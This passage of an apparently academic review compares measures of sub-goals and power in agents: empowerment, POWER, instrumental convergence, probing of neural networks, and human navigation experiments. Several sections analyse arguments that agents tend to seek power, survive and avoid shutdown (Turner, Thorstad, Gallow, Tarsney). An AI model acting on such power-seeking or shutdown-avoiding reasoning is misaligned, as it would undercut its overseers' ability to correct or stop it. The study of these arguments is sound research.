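| 3 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.32 |
| 4 or more | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

With a horizon of one step, the mouths have the highest score because they have the most neighbours. With two steps, D has the highest score because the agent can reach L1, L2, R1, R2 or D itself. With four steps, the agent can reach all seven states from any state, so they all have the same empowerment. The horizon has to suit the size of the rooms, but the definition doesn't include a rule for choosing it.

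Turner and colleagues object that the horizon is arbitrary and takes no account of the agent's discount factor. A longer horizon may not solve this, because empowerment can keep changing as the horizon grows. Suppose a hall opens onto four side rooms and the agent has to move at each step. Its empowerment in the hall is 2 bits if the horizon is an odd number of steps, because it can end up in any of the four rooms, and zero if the number is even, because it always ends up back in the hall.

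POWER handles such cases better, and its discount factor is already part of the agent's task. But the discount factor affects the ranking much as the horizon does. On the two-room graph, raising either one moves D above the mouths.

Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment ignores the states an agent passes through on the way. Suppose one diner can choose either of two cafés for lunch and either of two restaurants for dinner, while another has to eat dinner at the restaurant next to the café they chose. Both can reach two places at lunchtime and two at dinnertime, so they have the same empowerment, but the first has more control over the day. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the information actions carry about the whole path might correct this.

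Maximising empowerment may disadvantage any agent that needs to learn. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment and its plasticity (how far its observations can influence its actions) cannot together exceed a fixed limit over a given period. An agent whose empowerment reached that limit could not respond to anything it observed, including evidence that its plan was failing.

### Goal-directed empowerment

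An agent that only maximises empowerment has no reason to visit R1 if another state gives it more control. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, bring the goal back in by limiting which action sequences count. They maximise the same information as before, subject to

E[Q(s,A₁…Aₕ)] ≥ Q̄

Here h is the horizon, Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence and then acts optimally, and Q̄ is the lowest average the agent will accept.

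For example, suppose an agent at D has R1 as its goal, with a penalty of 1 for each move. Its next two moves can take it to five states. If it must take the shortest route, which is two moves, it can end in only one of these states, so its goal-directed empowerment is zero. If it can take an average of three moves to reach the goal, its goal-directed empowerment is 1.89 bits. At an average of 4.2 moves, it has the full 2.32 bits because it can end in each of the five states with equal probability.

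Catenacci Volpi and Polani computed policies for small grids in which the agent loses reward on each step until it reaches the goal. A weight μ sets how much that reward counts relative to empowerment. On a nine-by-nine grid, the agent averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment with μ = 0. When μ was high enough to make its behaviour optimal, it had almost none in most squares. With μ = 0.25, it still reached the goal but went through squares with high empowerment when it could.

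Keeping choices open can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. In another grid, the shortest route went through a narrow tunnel. With μ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, with μ = 0.04 it stopped one square inside, and with μ = 0.17 it reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that stopping could make sense for an agent that expects its goal to change.

They tested a related idea by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. One agent had started along the shortest route, through a tunnel, and the other had taken a longer route through squares with higher empowerment. Over 10,000 simulations, the second agent did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. The comparison counts only reward after the goal moved, so it leaves out any disadvantage of the longer route before then. It is weak evidence that the longer route was worth taking.

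In another experiment, the agent could choose between two goals. The route to one had an extra penalty, and the route to the other had squares where moves often slipped sideways. With μ = 10.2, the agent crossed the slippery squares, as an optimal agent would, but with μ = 6.7 it took the route with the penalty to keep control. In both cases it first followed a central corridor that led towards either goal, much as van Dijk's agents delayed committing to a goal to save information.

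### The choice of goals and states

All the averages depend on which goals are included and how likely each one is. If the target on the two-room graph is L1, L2 or LM with equal probability, LM has a POWER of 1 at γ = 0.9 and D has 0.93. Empowerment doesn't need a distribution over goals, but it gives equal weight to being able to reach each outcome the agent can detect.

POWER also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the modeller splits L1 into two neighbouring states, each connected to L2 and LM, and makes all eight states equally likely targets. At γ = 0.9, LM then has slightly more POWER than D, although the building has not changed.

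In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad uses the same weakness against the argument about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent does nothing there except count sheep, Dreamland is little different from being shut down. But it offers more choices than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

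One could reply that an agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad accepts this, but argues that reassigning rewards freely among the states is then no longer a good guide to what agents want. He also argues that we learn little about a particular agent from these reassignments. If its rewards make shutdown best, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those rewards would make it do something else.

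Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since designers usually try to choose good ones. They say it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it depends on how people design and train agents, so counting reassignments cannot establish it.

### Agents that do not act optimally

V\*_R assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every reward function, which trained agents rarely do. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some choice of ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

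Another version of POWER replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually use. Suppose one room leads to two places that are easy to find, while another leads to three places, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second room, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random has more in the first because it will probably never discover the two hard-to-find places.

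This version addresses the objection to the definition, but calculating it requires knowing what the agent would learn to do under each reward function. The original theorem covers only optimal policies. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, although any such extension depends on assumptions about how changing an agent's goal affects its training.

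### Whether power is useful whatever you want

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, if each of two meals is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to you, choosing for yourself is worth 2/3 on average, while tossing a coin is worth 1/2. He also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

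According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents may also favour keeping their choices open, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people could reduce the agents' choices by leaving them with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. Power is trivially useful if it means being able to pursue your ends without any downside.

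Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. In his model, a position offers a set of lotteries, each of which gives probabilities to the possible final outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no possible goals and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney compares four senses in which position X can give more power than position Y:

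| X has more power than Y if | Given the choice, a random agent |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's, so X improves on Y in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| the first condition holds after relabelling outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
| the second condition holds after relabelling outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

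Tarsney accepts that the first two results are simple, but he doesn't think they are uninformative. They imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to gain power. They also apply to more specific sub-goals, such as surviving and getting free information. Death would leave an agent with only one lottery. If the agent survives, it can usually still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Free information never removes a choice, because the agent can ignore it.

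Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so all four conditions may fail. Suppose one restaurant lets you rule out one of three dishes and serves you either of the others at random. A second restaurant serves the dish you ask for with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. If you dislike one dish and are happy with the other two, the first restaurant satisfies you every time and the second satisfies you four times in five. If you like only one dish, the first satisfies you half the time and the second satisfies you three times in five.

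Which restaurant gives you more useful power therefore depends on what you are like, even if nobody knows which dishes you prefer. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no ranking of all positions can predict the choices of random agents without further assumptions about their utilities. The proof also applies to any single number proposed as a measure of power. POWER can rank every state only because the modeller supplies a distribution of reward functions.

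Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for any expected utility maximiser, and coming close to it is almost as good. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world where many agents hold power and seeking more of it is risky. One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If a group is ordering pizza and everyone will accept whatever anyone suggests, each person has absolute power over the toppings.

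## Sub-goals as states inside the agent

A state can be useful for many goals without a particular agent aiming for it. Suppose two agents on the two-room graph always want R1. The first follows a table that gives one move for each state: from L1 go to LM, from LM go to D, and so on. The second writes "get to D" in its memory, chooses moves that bring it closer to D, and deletes the note when it arrives. Both take the same path. On one view, only the second agent has the doorway as a sub-goal, because a sub-goal is something inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers its actions until the agent reaches the outcome or gives it up.

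### Programs that store their sub-goals

The General Problem Solver (GPS), an early AI program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, creates its sub-goals by means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator (a permitted change to the state) that would reduce it. If GPS can't apply the operator yet, it sets a sub-goal of reaching a state where it can.

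Suppose the doorway is locked again, with the key at L2, and the program has to get an agent from L1 to R1. The program first finds the difference that the agent is in the wrong room. Crossing the doorway would remove this difference, but the agent has no key, so the program sets up the sub-goal of having the key. That leads to another sub-goal, being at L2. Once the agent has the key, the program returns to the step of crossing the doorway.

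*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* explains that the program must be given a table of which operators help with which differences, and that it can handle only well-defined problems such as logic proofs and word puzzles.

In *The Research of Allen Newell*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace Newell's work from GPS to Soar, a general architecture for intelligent behaviour. Soar creates a sub-goal whenever it reaches an impasse, meaning that its rules do not settle what to do next. At LM, for example, a Soar agent might consider moving to L1, L2 or D but have no rule for choosing between them. Its sub-goal is then to make that choice, which it can do by simulating each move. When it finds a reason to prefer D, the impasse and the sub-goal both end.

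Soar also stores the result as a new rule, so the same impasse does not occur again. With enough practice, the agent would walk the same route from L1 to R1 without creating any sub-goals. In this sense, an agent has sub-goals only when it works on problems it has not yet learned to solve.

### Goals that lapse with their reasons

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, use logic to specify when an agent can drop a goal. Their relativised goal has a reason attached. An agent x has p as a persistent goal relative to a reason q if

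GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that p holds in every future x has chosen to pursue. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true later, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever happens, a happens first. In words, the agent wants p, believes it does not have p yet, and will not stop wanting p until it believes that it has achieved p, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds.

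In the locked-door example, let p be "the agent has the key" and q be "the agent needs the key to get to R1". If the agent learns that someone has unlocked the door, it stops believing q and can drop the goal of getting the key. If q were just "the agent wants to get to R1", the agent would still believe q after learning that the door was unlocked, so it would still have to fetch the key.

The formula allows the agent to drop the goal of getting the key in this case but does not force it to, so an agent that kept looking for the key after losing interest in R1 would still satisfy the definition. To rule this out, one has to add a rule that the agent drops p when it believes that q is false. The other two conditions do force the agent to drop the goal, because Cohen and Levesque's agents choose only among futures that they believe possible. An agent that believes it has the key cannot still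 be pursuing a future in which it has yet to get it, and the same applies if it believes that the key is gone for good.

Without q, the agent would keep a goal until it believed that it had achieved the goal or could not achieve it. Rao and Georgeff (1991) call such an agent fanatically committed in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. It would fetch the key even if it already knew that the door was open.

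The definition wrongly counts some side effects as sub-goals. The dentist who expects every extraction to hurt can choose only futures that contain pain, and this stays true until the pain has happened. The pain therefore meets every condition, although she would happily use an anaesthetic to prevent it. To exclude the pain, the definition would need a test like the one in the causal account.

### Looking for sub-goals in a neural network

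A neural network has no list of goals to read. It turns its input into an output through layers of numbers, its activations, and researchers have to work out what those numbers represent. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activations. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights wₖ and computes the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose g is (2, −1), the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and the weights for "right" are (0, 1). "Left" then scores 2 and "right" scores −1, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 95 per cent for "left".

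Researchers train the probe on many examples with known answers while leaving the network unchanged, then test it on new examples. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. Because a probe might compute the answer itself, training a second probe on the network's raw input is a useful comparison.

Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network on the two-room graph records only that it is in the left room and that its goal is in the right room. A probe for "will cross the doorway" would be perfectly accurate, although nothing in the network represents crossing the doorway as something to bring about. Researchers therefore also intervene, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. A common method is to add the probe's own weights to the activations:

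g′ = g + wₖ

If the weights for "left" really point to something that steers the agent, adding them should make it go left.

### Planned routes in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) applies both methods to a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was trained by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model for predicting the effects of its actions. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

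The researchers probed for two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each of the main probes took as input only the 32 numbers for one square. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every case with no false positives. In the second layer, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given the raw input for the square scored at most 0.31.

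Across the whole board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Getting a particular box to a particular target is a natural sub-goal in Sokoban, and the network sometimes changed these pairings before it acted. In one example, the routes first led two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes could not reach any other. A few updates later, the other box had a route to a different target. This looks like dropping a sub-goal that proved unworkable, though Bush and colleagues present such examples as qualitative evidence. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, the plans they decoded became better predictions of what it later did.

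To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers then added the weights for "never" to squares on the short option and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of a similar size.

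| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random weights succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most of these comparisons, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route. The probe weights succeeded much more often, which is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probes decode.

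Another experiment comes closer to the idea of acting for the sake of something. In each of 200 further levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent made this mistake in every level unless it was given extra steps of computation before moving. At the entrance square, Bush and colleagues then added the weights for stepping into the corridor, but nothing about the box. When they did this in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Making the network represent a later step led it to take an earlier step that the later one required.

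The same levels show that how easily a probe can read a representation is a poor guide to how much it affects what the agent does in a given situation. When the researchers instead added the weights for pushing the box out of the way, the change in the second layer worked no better than adding random weights. Yet the probes read box pushes most accurately in that layer, and changing its activations did affect the box's route in the earlier levels.

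Hand-made levels might also be too easy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests its probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve, on the grounds that most simple levels do not require long-term planning. Some of the probes predict the next box and the next target, which are closer to sub-goals than the direction of a single push. In the same study, replacing the last part of the network with probes let the rest solve harder puzzles on grids larger than those it had trained on.

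It is less clear whether the Sokoban network holds on to a sub-goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" part of their changes at every step, and the directional part until the agent had made the relevant move. The network may rebuild its plan from the board each time instead of keeping it, in which case a single change might soon disappear.

### Sub-goals in models that predict actions

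*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that learned by predicting other agents' next actions, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. In one environment, an agent had to step on coloured squares in a set order on a seven-by-seven grid. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to do the same by controlling its joints. The training recordings contained no rewards or sub-goal labels.

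On the grid, each sub-goal was one of four pairs of colours. A linear probe identified the current sub-goal with an accuracy of about 30 per cent in the early layers of a six-layer network and about 50 per cent from the middle onwards, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The task is hard partly because an agent's first few moves may fit several sub-goals. Consistent with this, the probe assigned a higher probability to the right one as the agent moved.

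These sub-goals belonged to the agents in the recordings. A network can represent another agent's goal without having that goal itself, just as a chess player can recognize an opponent's plan. But when the same network generates its own actions, the representation may steer them.

To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate controller for each sub-goal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

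e ← e + Ue

Switching on the right controllers in the right order let the network complete tasks it had never seen. On the grid, each recording contained three sub-goals, while the new task had six in an unfamiliar order. The probe could read the sub-goal all the way to the last layer, but the controllers worked best near the middle of the network, so again the best place to read a sub-goal may not be the best place to change it.

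The researchers had used labels to train these controllers, so the controllers might have added something that the network lacked. They therefore built a further module that had to find the sub-goals without labels. At each step, it proposes a new code z̃ₜ for a controller and mixes it with the old one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The module keeps its current code when βₜ is close to 0 and switches to the new one when βₜ is close to 1. After training, βₜ stayed near 0 for long stretches and rose to about 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed sub-goal. During training the module had access to the whole recording, including the agent's later actions, so it did not have to predict these changes. βₜ tracked them only when the original network was left unchanged. When the two were trained together, the module usually switched once at the start and never again, which suggests that the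 earlier training had already organised the network around the sub-goals.

The codes also had some effect on behaviour in new situations. For example, adding a code for "go to blue" partway through the robot's walk could make it turn round. Across all such tests, the robot reached the chosen colour in 36 per cent of attempts with the code and 23 per cent without it. When the researchers asked for two colours in an order that the recordings never contained, the success rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. These effects are much weaker than those in Sokoban, though the codes came from random samples in other layouts.

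Holding each code for several steps greatly improved learning. The agent got a reward only for completing a whole sequence. Choosing single actions gave it roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ordinary reinforcement learning had not solved the task after a million attempts. An agent that chose codes and kept each one until the module switched learned the task. When the agent had to choose a new code at every step, it did fairly well at first but failed to improve.

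The networks in these experiments are small, and Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the tasks were built around sub-goals. They also cite some evidence from language models. One line of work shows that a model's activations carry information about the next four tokens (words or parts of words). In a 2025 study of a model writing rhyming poems, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers found that the model represented a possible rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. When they suppressed or replaced that word, the model wrote a different line that led to a different ending. The rhyme is fairly clearly an intermediate objective, but choosing a word one line ahead is very different from pursuing a sub-goal through hours of work.

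### What an internal state means

The person who designs a probe also chooses its labels, and more than one set of labels may fit. Bush and colleagues tried several. Predicting whether the agent would ever step onto a square was slightly easier than predicting the direction of that step. The direction in which the agent would leave a square was harder to predict than the direction in which it would arrive, but probes could still predict it. Probes for the agent's action a set number of steps ahead did only a little better than probes on the raw input, even though they were given the activations for the whole board. The network's plan therefore seems to represent what will happen on each square but not when, and the researchers' choice of labels did not guarantee this result. It is less certain which of the other labels fits best.

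*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the deeper problem that the meaning of an internal state may depend on things outside the agent. In its example, a mouse learns to find cheese but represents only something yellow. Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. The same problem would arise if a probe on the two-room graph found a state that meant either "get to the doorway" or "get to the square with two neighbours". The doorway, D, is the only state outside a room, but the four inner states also have two neighbours, so changing the internal state and watching where the agent goes could distinguish these two descriptions. No test on that graph could distinguish "get to the doorway" from "get to the state between LM and RM", because both describe the same place.

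The paper also argues that different systems can pursue the same goal with different internal states. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier given their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is a good reason not to expect a probe for one network to work on another. The result is less relevant to the studies above, whose probes read the activations of a single network as it ran and succeeded on new examples. The two tasks were also simple classification problems that required no planning.

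### Agents that represent no sub-goal

Some agents may complete every intermediate step without representing any of them as a target. The same paper cites research on mice whose brain cells tracked how far they had progressed towards a goal, whatever the goal was. A mouse could in principle follow a sequence of steps this way without representing where each step ends. The agent with the table is a simpler case. It crosses the doorway every time, but its table contains only the next move from each state.

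Intervention experiments partly answer this objection by showing that some trained networks have internal states that represent intermediate outcomes and affect what the network does, even though nobody built those states in. They can't show that every agent needs such states, and the table agent clearly doesn't. Someone who thinks the table agent still has the doorway as a sub-goal has to define sub-goals by something else, such as the agent's behaviour or the reason its designer filled in the table that way.

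The two kinds of agent differ in at least one way. Changing the table's entry for D changes only what the agent does at D, so it still walks from L1 to LM and on to the doorway as before. In the Sokoban network, changing what the network represented about the corridor entrance changed how the agent moved a box before it got there.

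## Whether the measures pick out the same sub-goals

Looking for sub-goals inside an agent requires access to the agent. Most of the other measures need only a map and a set of tasks, so researchers can calculate them on the same graph and see whether they select the same states. No agreed standard exists to check them against. *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (2024) notes that sub-goals lack a unified mathematical definition and lists several rival ones, including states midway between the start and the goal, states that successful paths share, and states where the goal affects the agent's decision. For the journey from L1 to R1 on the two-room graph, the midway state is the doorway, D. The shared states are LM, D and RM, and the goal affects the decision most at RM.

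### Scores on the two-room graph

The table lists the scores from earlier sections and adds each state's number of neighbours and the average length of a random walk that has to visit the state on the way to its goal. Without that requirement, the walk takes 14.7 moves on average. Measures that depend on tasks or goals are calculated with all tasks or goals equally likely.

| Measure | D | LM, RM | L1, L2, R1, R2 | Best |
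|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 9 | 8 | 0 | D |
| Best normalised cuts it borders | 2 | 1 | 0 | D |
| Search steps saved per task, iterative deepening | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0 | D |
| Search steps saved per task, breadth-first | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Moves in a random walk through the state | 19.8 | 22.1 | 28.2 | D |
| Number of neighbours | 2 | 3 | 2 | mouths |
| Goal information, in bits | 1 | 1.25 | 0.65 | mouths |
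| New goal information on crossing from the other room, in bits | 0 | 1 | – | mouths |
| Empowerment over 1 step, in bits | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | mouths |
| Empowerment over 2 steps, in bits | 2.32 | 2 | 2 | D |
| Empowerment over 4 or more steps, in bits | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | tie |
| POWER, γ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 | mouths |
| POWER, γ = 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | D |

The table has no row for landmarks or intended outcomes because both definitions give a yes or no for one task at a time. For the journey from L1 to R1, they also give the same answer for D as for the mouths.

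The measures broadly agree that the inner states are not the best sub-goals, since these never rank first except in a tie. They disagree about whether D or the mouths should rank higher. Betweenness favors D because it counts the journeys that pass through a state, and journeys between one more pair of states must pass through D than through either mouth. Goal information favors the mouths because it depends on the choice of next move, and an agent has three possible moves at a mouth but only two at D.

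A longer corridor makes the difference clearer. If three states in a row replace D, the middle one has a betweenness of 16 and each mouth has 12. But an agent crossing from the left still needs no new information about its goal until it reaches RM. The middle of the corridor would be the better place for a robot charging point, and RM would be the better place for a robot to stop and check its instructions. I don't think either choice reflects a mistake about what a sub-goal is.

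Empowerment scores at different horizons can disagree, because the horizon determines which states are within reach. Across the seven states, the one-step and two-step scores have a correlation of −0.26. Empowerment also doesn't depend on the agent's goal. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which studies agents that must acquire a capability before they can reach a goal, points out that a useless "decoy" capability can raise empowerment as much as the one the agent needs. Suppose the doorway is locked, with its key at L2, and a second key at L1 opens a storeroom as large as the right-hand room. Empowerment could then be as high with the storeroom key as with the door key, even if every goal is in the right-hand room.

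### The comparison on 11,117 graphs

Seven states are too few to show how often such disagreements arise. Correa and colleagues compared eight sets of predictions on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states and two-way edges. Three came from their own theory, using iterative deepening, breadth-first search and a random walk. Two came from other theories of ideal sub-goals, by Solway and colleagues (the shortest description of good behaviour) and by Tomov and colleagues (hidden clusters). The other three were simple rules based on betweenness, number of neighbours, and a version of the normalised cut.

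Each method scored all eight states of each graph. For the planning-cost theory, a state's score was the value of having it as the only sub-goal. For each pair of methods, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores on each graph, then averaged the correlations over all the graphs. The correlation is undefined if either method scores every state equally, as breadth-first search does on the two-room graph, so they left such graphs out of that pair's average.

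Planning cost with iterative deepening correlated strongly with betweenness, although Correa and colleagues know of no proof that links them. Planning cost with a random walk correlated strongly with the number of neighbours, and both correlated moderately with the normalised cut. The remaining three methods (planning cost with breadth-first search and the theories of Solway and Tomov) did not closely match any other. The three versions of the planning-cost theory fell into three different groups, so the choice of search algorithm matters as much as the choice of theory.

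The random-walk result has a partial explanation. A walk that must visit state z first has to get from its start to z, then from z to its goal. Averaged over all tasks, its length equals the average round trip between z and the other states. In an appendix, Correa and colleagues consider graphs where every state has the same number of neighbours, d. The value of z as a sub-goal is then

V(z) = −(2m/d) Σₖ [1/(1 − λₖ)] (vₖ(z)² + 1/n)

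where n is the number of states and m the number of edges. Each vₖ is an eigenvector of the matrix of transition probabilities for a random walk, with eigenvalue λₖ, and the sum leaves out the eigenvector that is the same everywhere. The eigenvector with the next highest eigenvalue has the largest weight. Keeping only that term ranks states by −v₂(z)², which is the score they use for the normalised cut. So the cut is a rough version of random-walk planning cost, at least on these graphs.

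On graphs with many connections between all their parts, a state with many neighbours is easy to reach by wandering, so counting neighbours works well. It works less well on graphs with a bottleneck, such as the two-room graph, where the mouths have more neighbours but D has a shorter average round trip.

### Why familiar test graphs cannot settle the question

Earlier studies usually compared theories on a few hand-picked graphs, such as a ten-state graph made of two clusters joined by one edge. Under almost every theory, the two ends of that edge are sub-goals. People reliably treat such graphs as hierarchical, but this doesn't help to choose between theories that all predict it.

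Correa and colleagues show that the theories make different predictions on less neatly structured graphs. In one graph, the bottleneck is a state instead of an edge, and the graph is not symmetrical around it. Betweenness and iterative deepening both select the bottleneck, but Tomov and colleagues' model may not, because it favours divisions with few connections between clusters and the bottleneck may not be on the boundary of such a division. In another graph, which has no obvious clusters, betweenness and iterative deepening favour two states from which every other state is at most two moves away, while Tomov and colleagues' model spreads its predictions over many states.

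Part of this disagreement arises because the theories of Solway and Tomov divide a map into regions, and someone then has to decide which boundary states count as sub-goals. If the two-room graph is divided between D and RM, the sub-goal could be D, RM, or both. For Solway and colleagues' theory, Correa and colleagues gave every boundary state the same score. That choice is reasonable, but the theory might have matched the others better under another rule.

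The averages come from graphs in which a state has edges to about half of the others on average. Bottlenecks are rare in such graphs, so the averages may not hold for road networks or buildings, which are usually much sparser. Two measures can also correlate strongly but disagree about the best sub-goal. On the two-room graph, betweenness and goal information have a correlation of 0.93, mostly because both give the inner states low scores, but one ranks D first and the other ranks the mouths first.

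### The sub-goals people choose

Correa and colleagues then tested which predictions match people's choices. A similar experiment by Solway and colleagues had used three graphs. The new one used 30, sampled at random from the 1,676 graphs that have at least ten tasks of three or more moves. To keep only people who had learned to find reasonably short routes, the analysis excluded anyone whose longer journeys in the second half of training took, on average, over 75 per cent more moves than necessary. This left 806 of the 952 people who finished, and between 21 and 30 of them saw each graph.

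Each participant learned one graph by making 60 journeys on it. The states were icons in random positions around a circle, so the distance between two icons did not indicate the number of moves between them. During a journey, the screen showed only the connections from the current state. After every four journeys, it showed all the connections, but each icon appeared only when the participant pointed at it.

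Half of the journeys took at least two moves. The other half were single moves, chosen by the program to even out the number of visits to each state. In pilot studies without these single moves, the states people visited most were also the ones that betweenness and iterative deepening predicted, so people could have given the predicted answers just by naming states they remembered. In the second half of training, people took a shortest path on 79 per cent of the longer journeys, up from 70 per cent in the first half.

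The participants then answered three kinds of question:

- **On the way:** for ten journeys, choose a location you would visit along the way.
- **Sub-goal:** for the same ten journeys, choose the location you would set as a sub-goal, or click on the goal if you would not set one.
- **Teleport:** choose one location for instant teleportation if you were to do the task again.

People who saw the same graph tended to give similar answers. The average correlation between one person's choices and the group's was 0.71 for the sub-goal question, 0.63 for the on-the-way question and 0.37 for the teleport question. The first two questions produced almost the same choices (a correlation of 0.98), while the teleport question had a correlation of 0.58 with each of them. Each person answered the teleport question only once, so its lower correlations don't necessarily make it a worse question.

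People's answers were somewhat related to how they moved. Those who chose a sub-goal more often, instead of clicking on the goal, had taken shorter routes (r = −0.29), though this may be because careful people do both. A more direct check used journeys that a person had both made and been asked about, and in which they had taken one of several shortest paths. The path they took included the state they later named as a sub-goal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected for a shortest path chosen at random. For the on-the-way question, the figures were 70.6 and 65.2 per cent. These differences are statistically reliable but small. Correa and colleagues think the true link is probably stronger, because people answered the questions minutes after making the journeys.

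To rank the theories, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each answer from one theory's scores, and measured how much better it did than random choice. Higher numbers mean a better fit:

| Prediction | Sub-goal | On the way | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
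| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited the state | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Normalised cut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness fitted best on all three questions, and iterative deepening came second on each. Iterative deepening was the best of the normative accounts, which derive sub-goals from what would be best for the agent. The same two theories, in the same order, also best predicted which of several shortest paths people had taken. The ranking was similar among the 603 people who said they had not drawn or photographed the map, so it did not depend on cheating.

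### What the fit to people supports

The experiment is good evidence that people choose sub-goals that lie on many short routes, and that they don't do this just by naming the places they have visited most. It is weaker evidence that they choose these sub-goals to save planning effort. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use betweenness as a quick way to find sub-goals that reduce planning effort. That would explain the results, but so would a preference for places that are useful on many journeys, whatever their effect on planning.

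The planning-cost theory also did well only with some search algorithms. With a random walk, it did worse than the record of visits on every question. Correa and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing iterative deepening with Solway and colleagues' theory, so they did not choose that algorithm after seeing the data. But they accept that the experiment provides little evidence about which algorithm people use, and the theory's predictions depend on the algorithm.

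The participants probably did not calculate betweenness exactly, but practice may be enough to give people an intuitive sense of it. Li and McClelland's neural networks still preferred high betweenness when extra single-move journeys evened out the number of visits. This preference rose sharply early in training and then partly faded, so they predict that people's preference will also weaken as they get to know a map, which would be easy to test.

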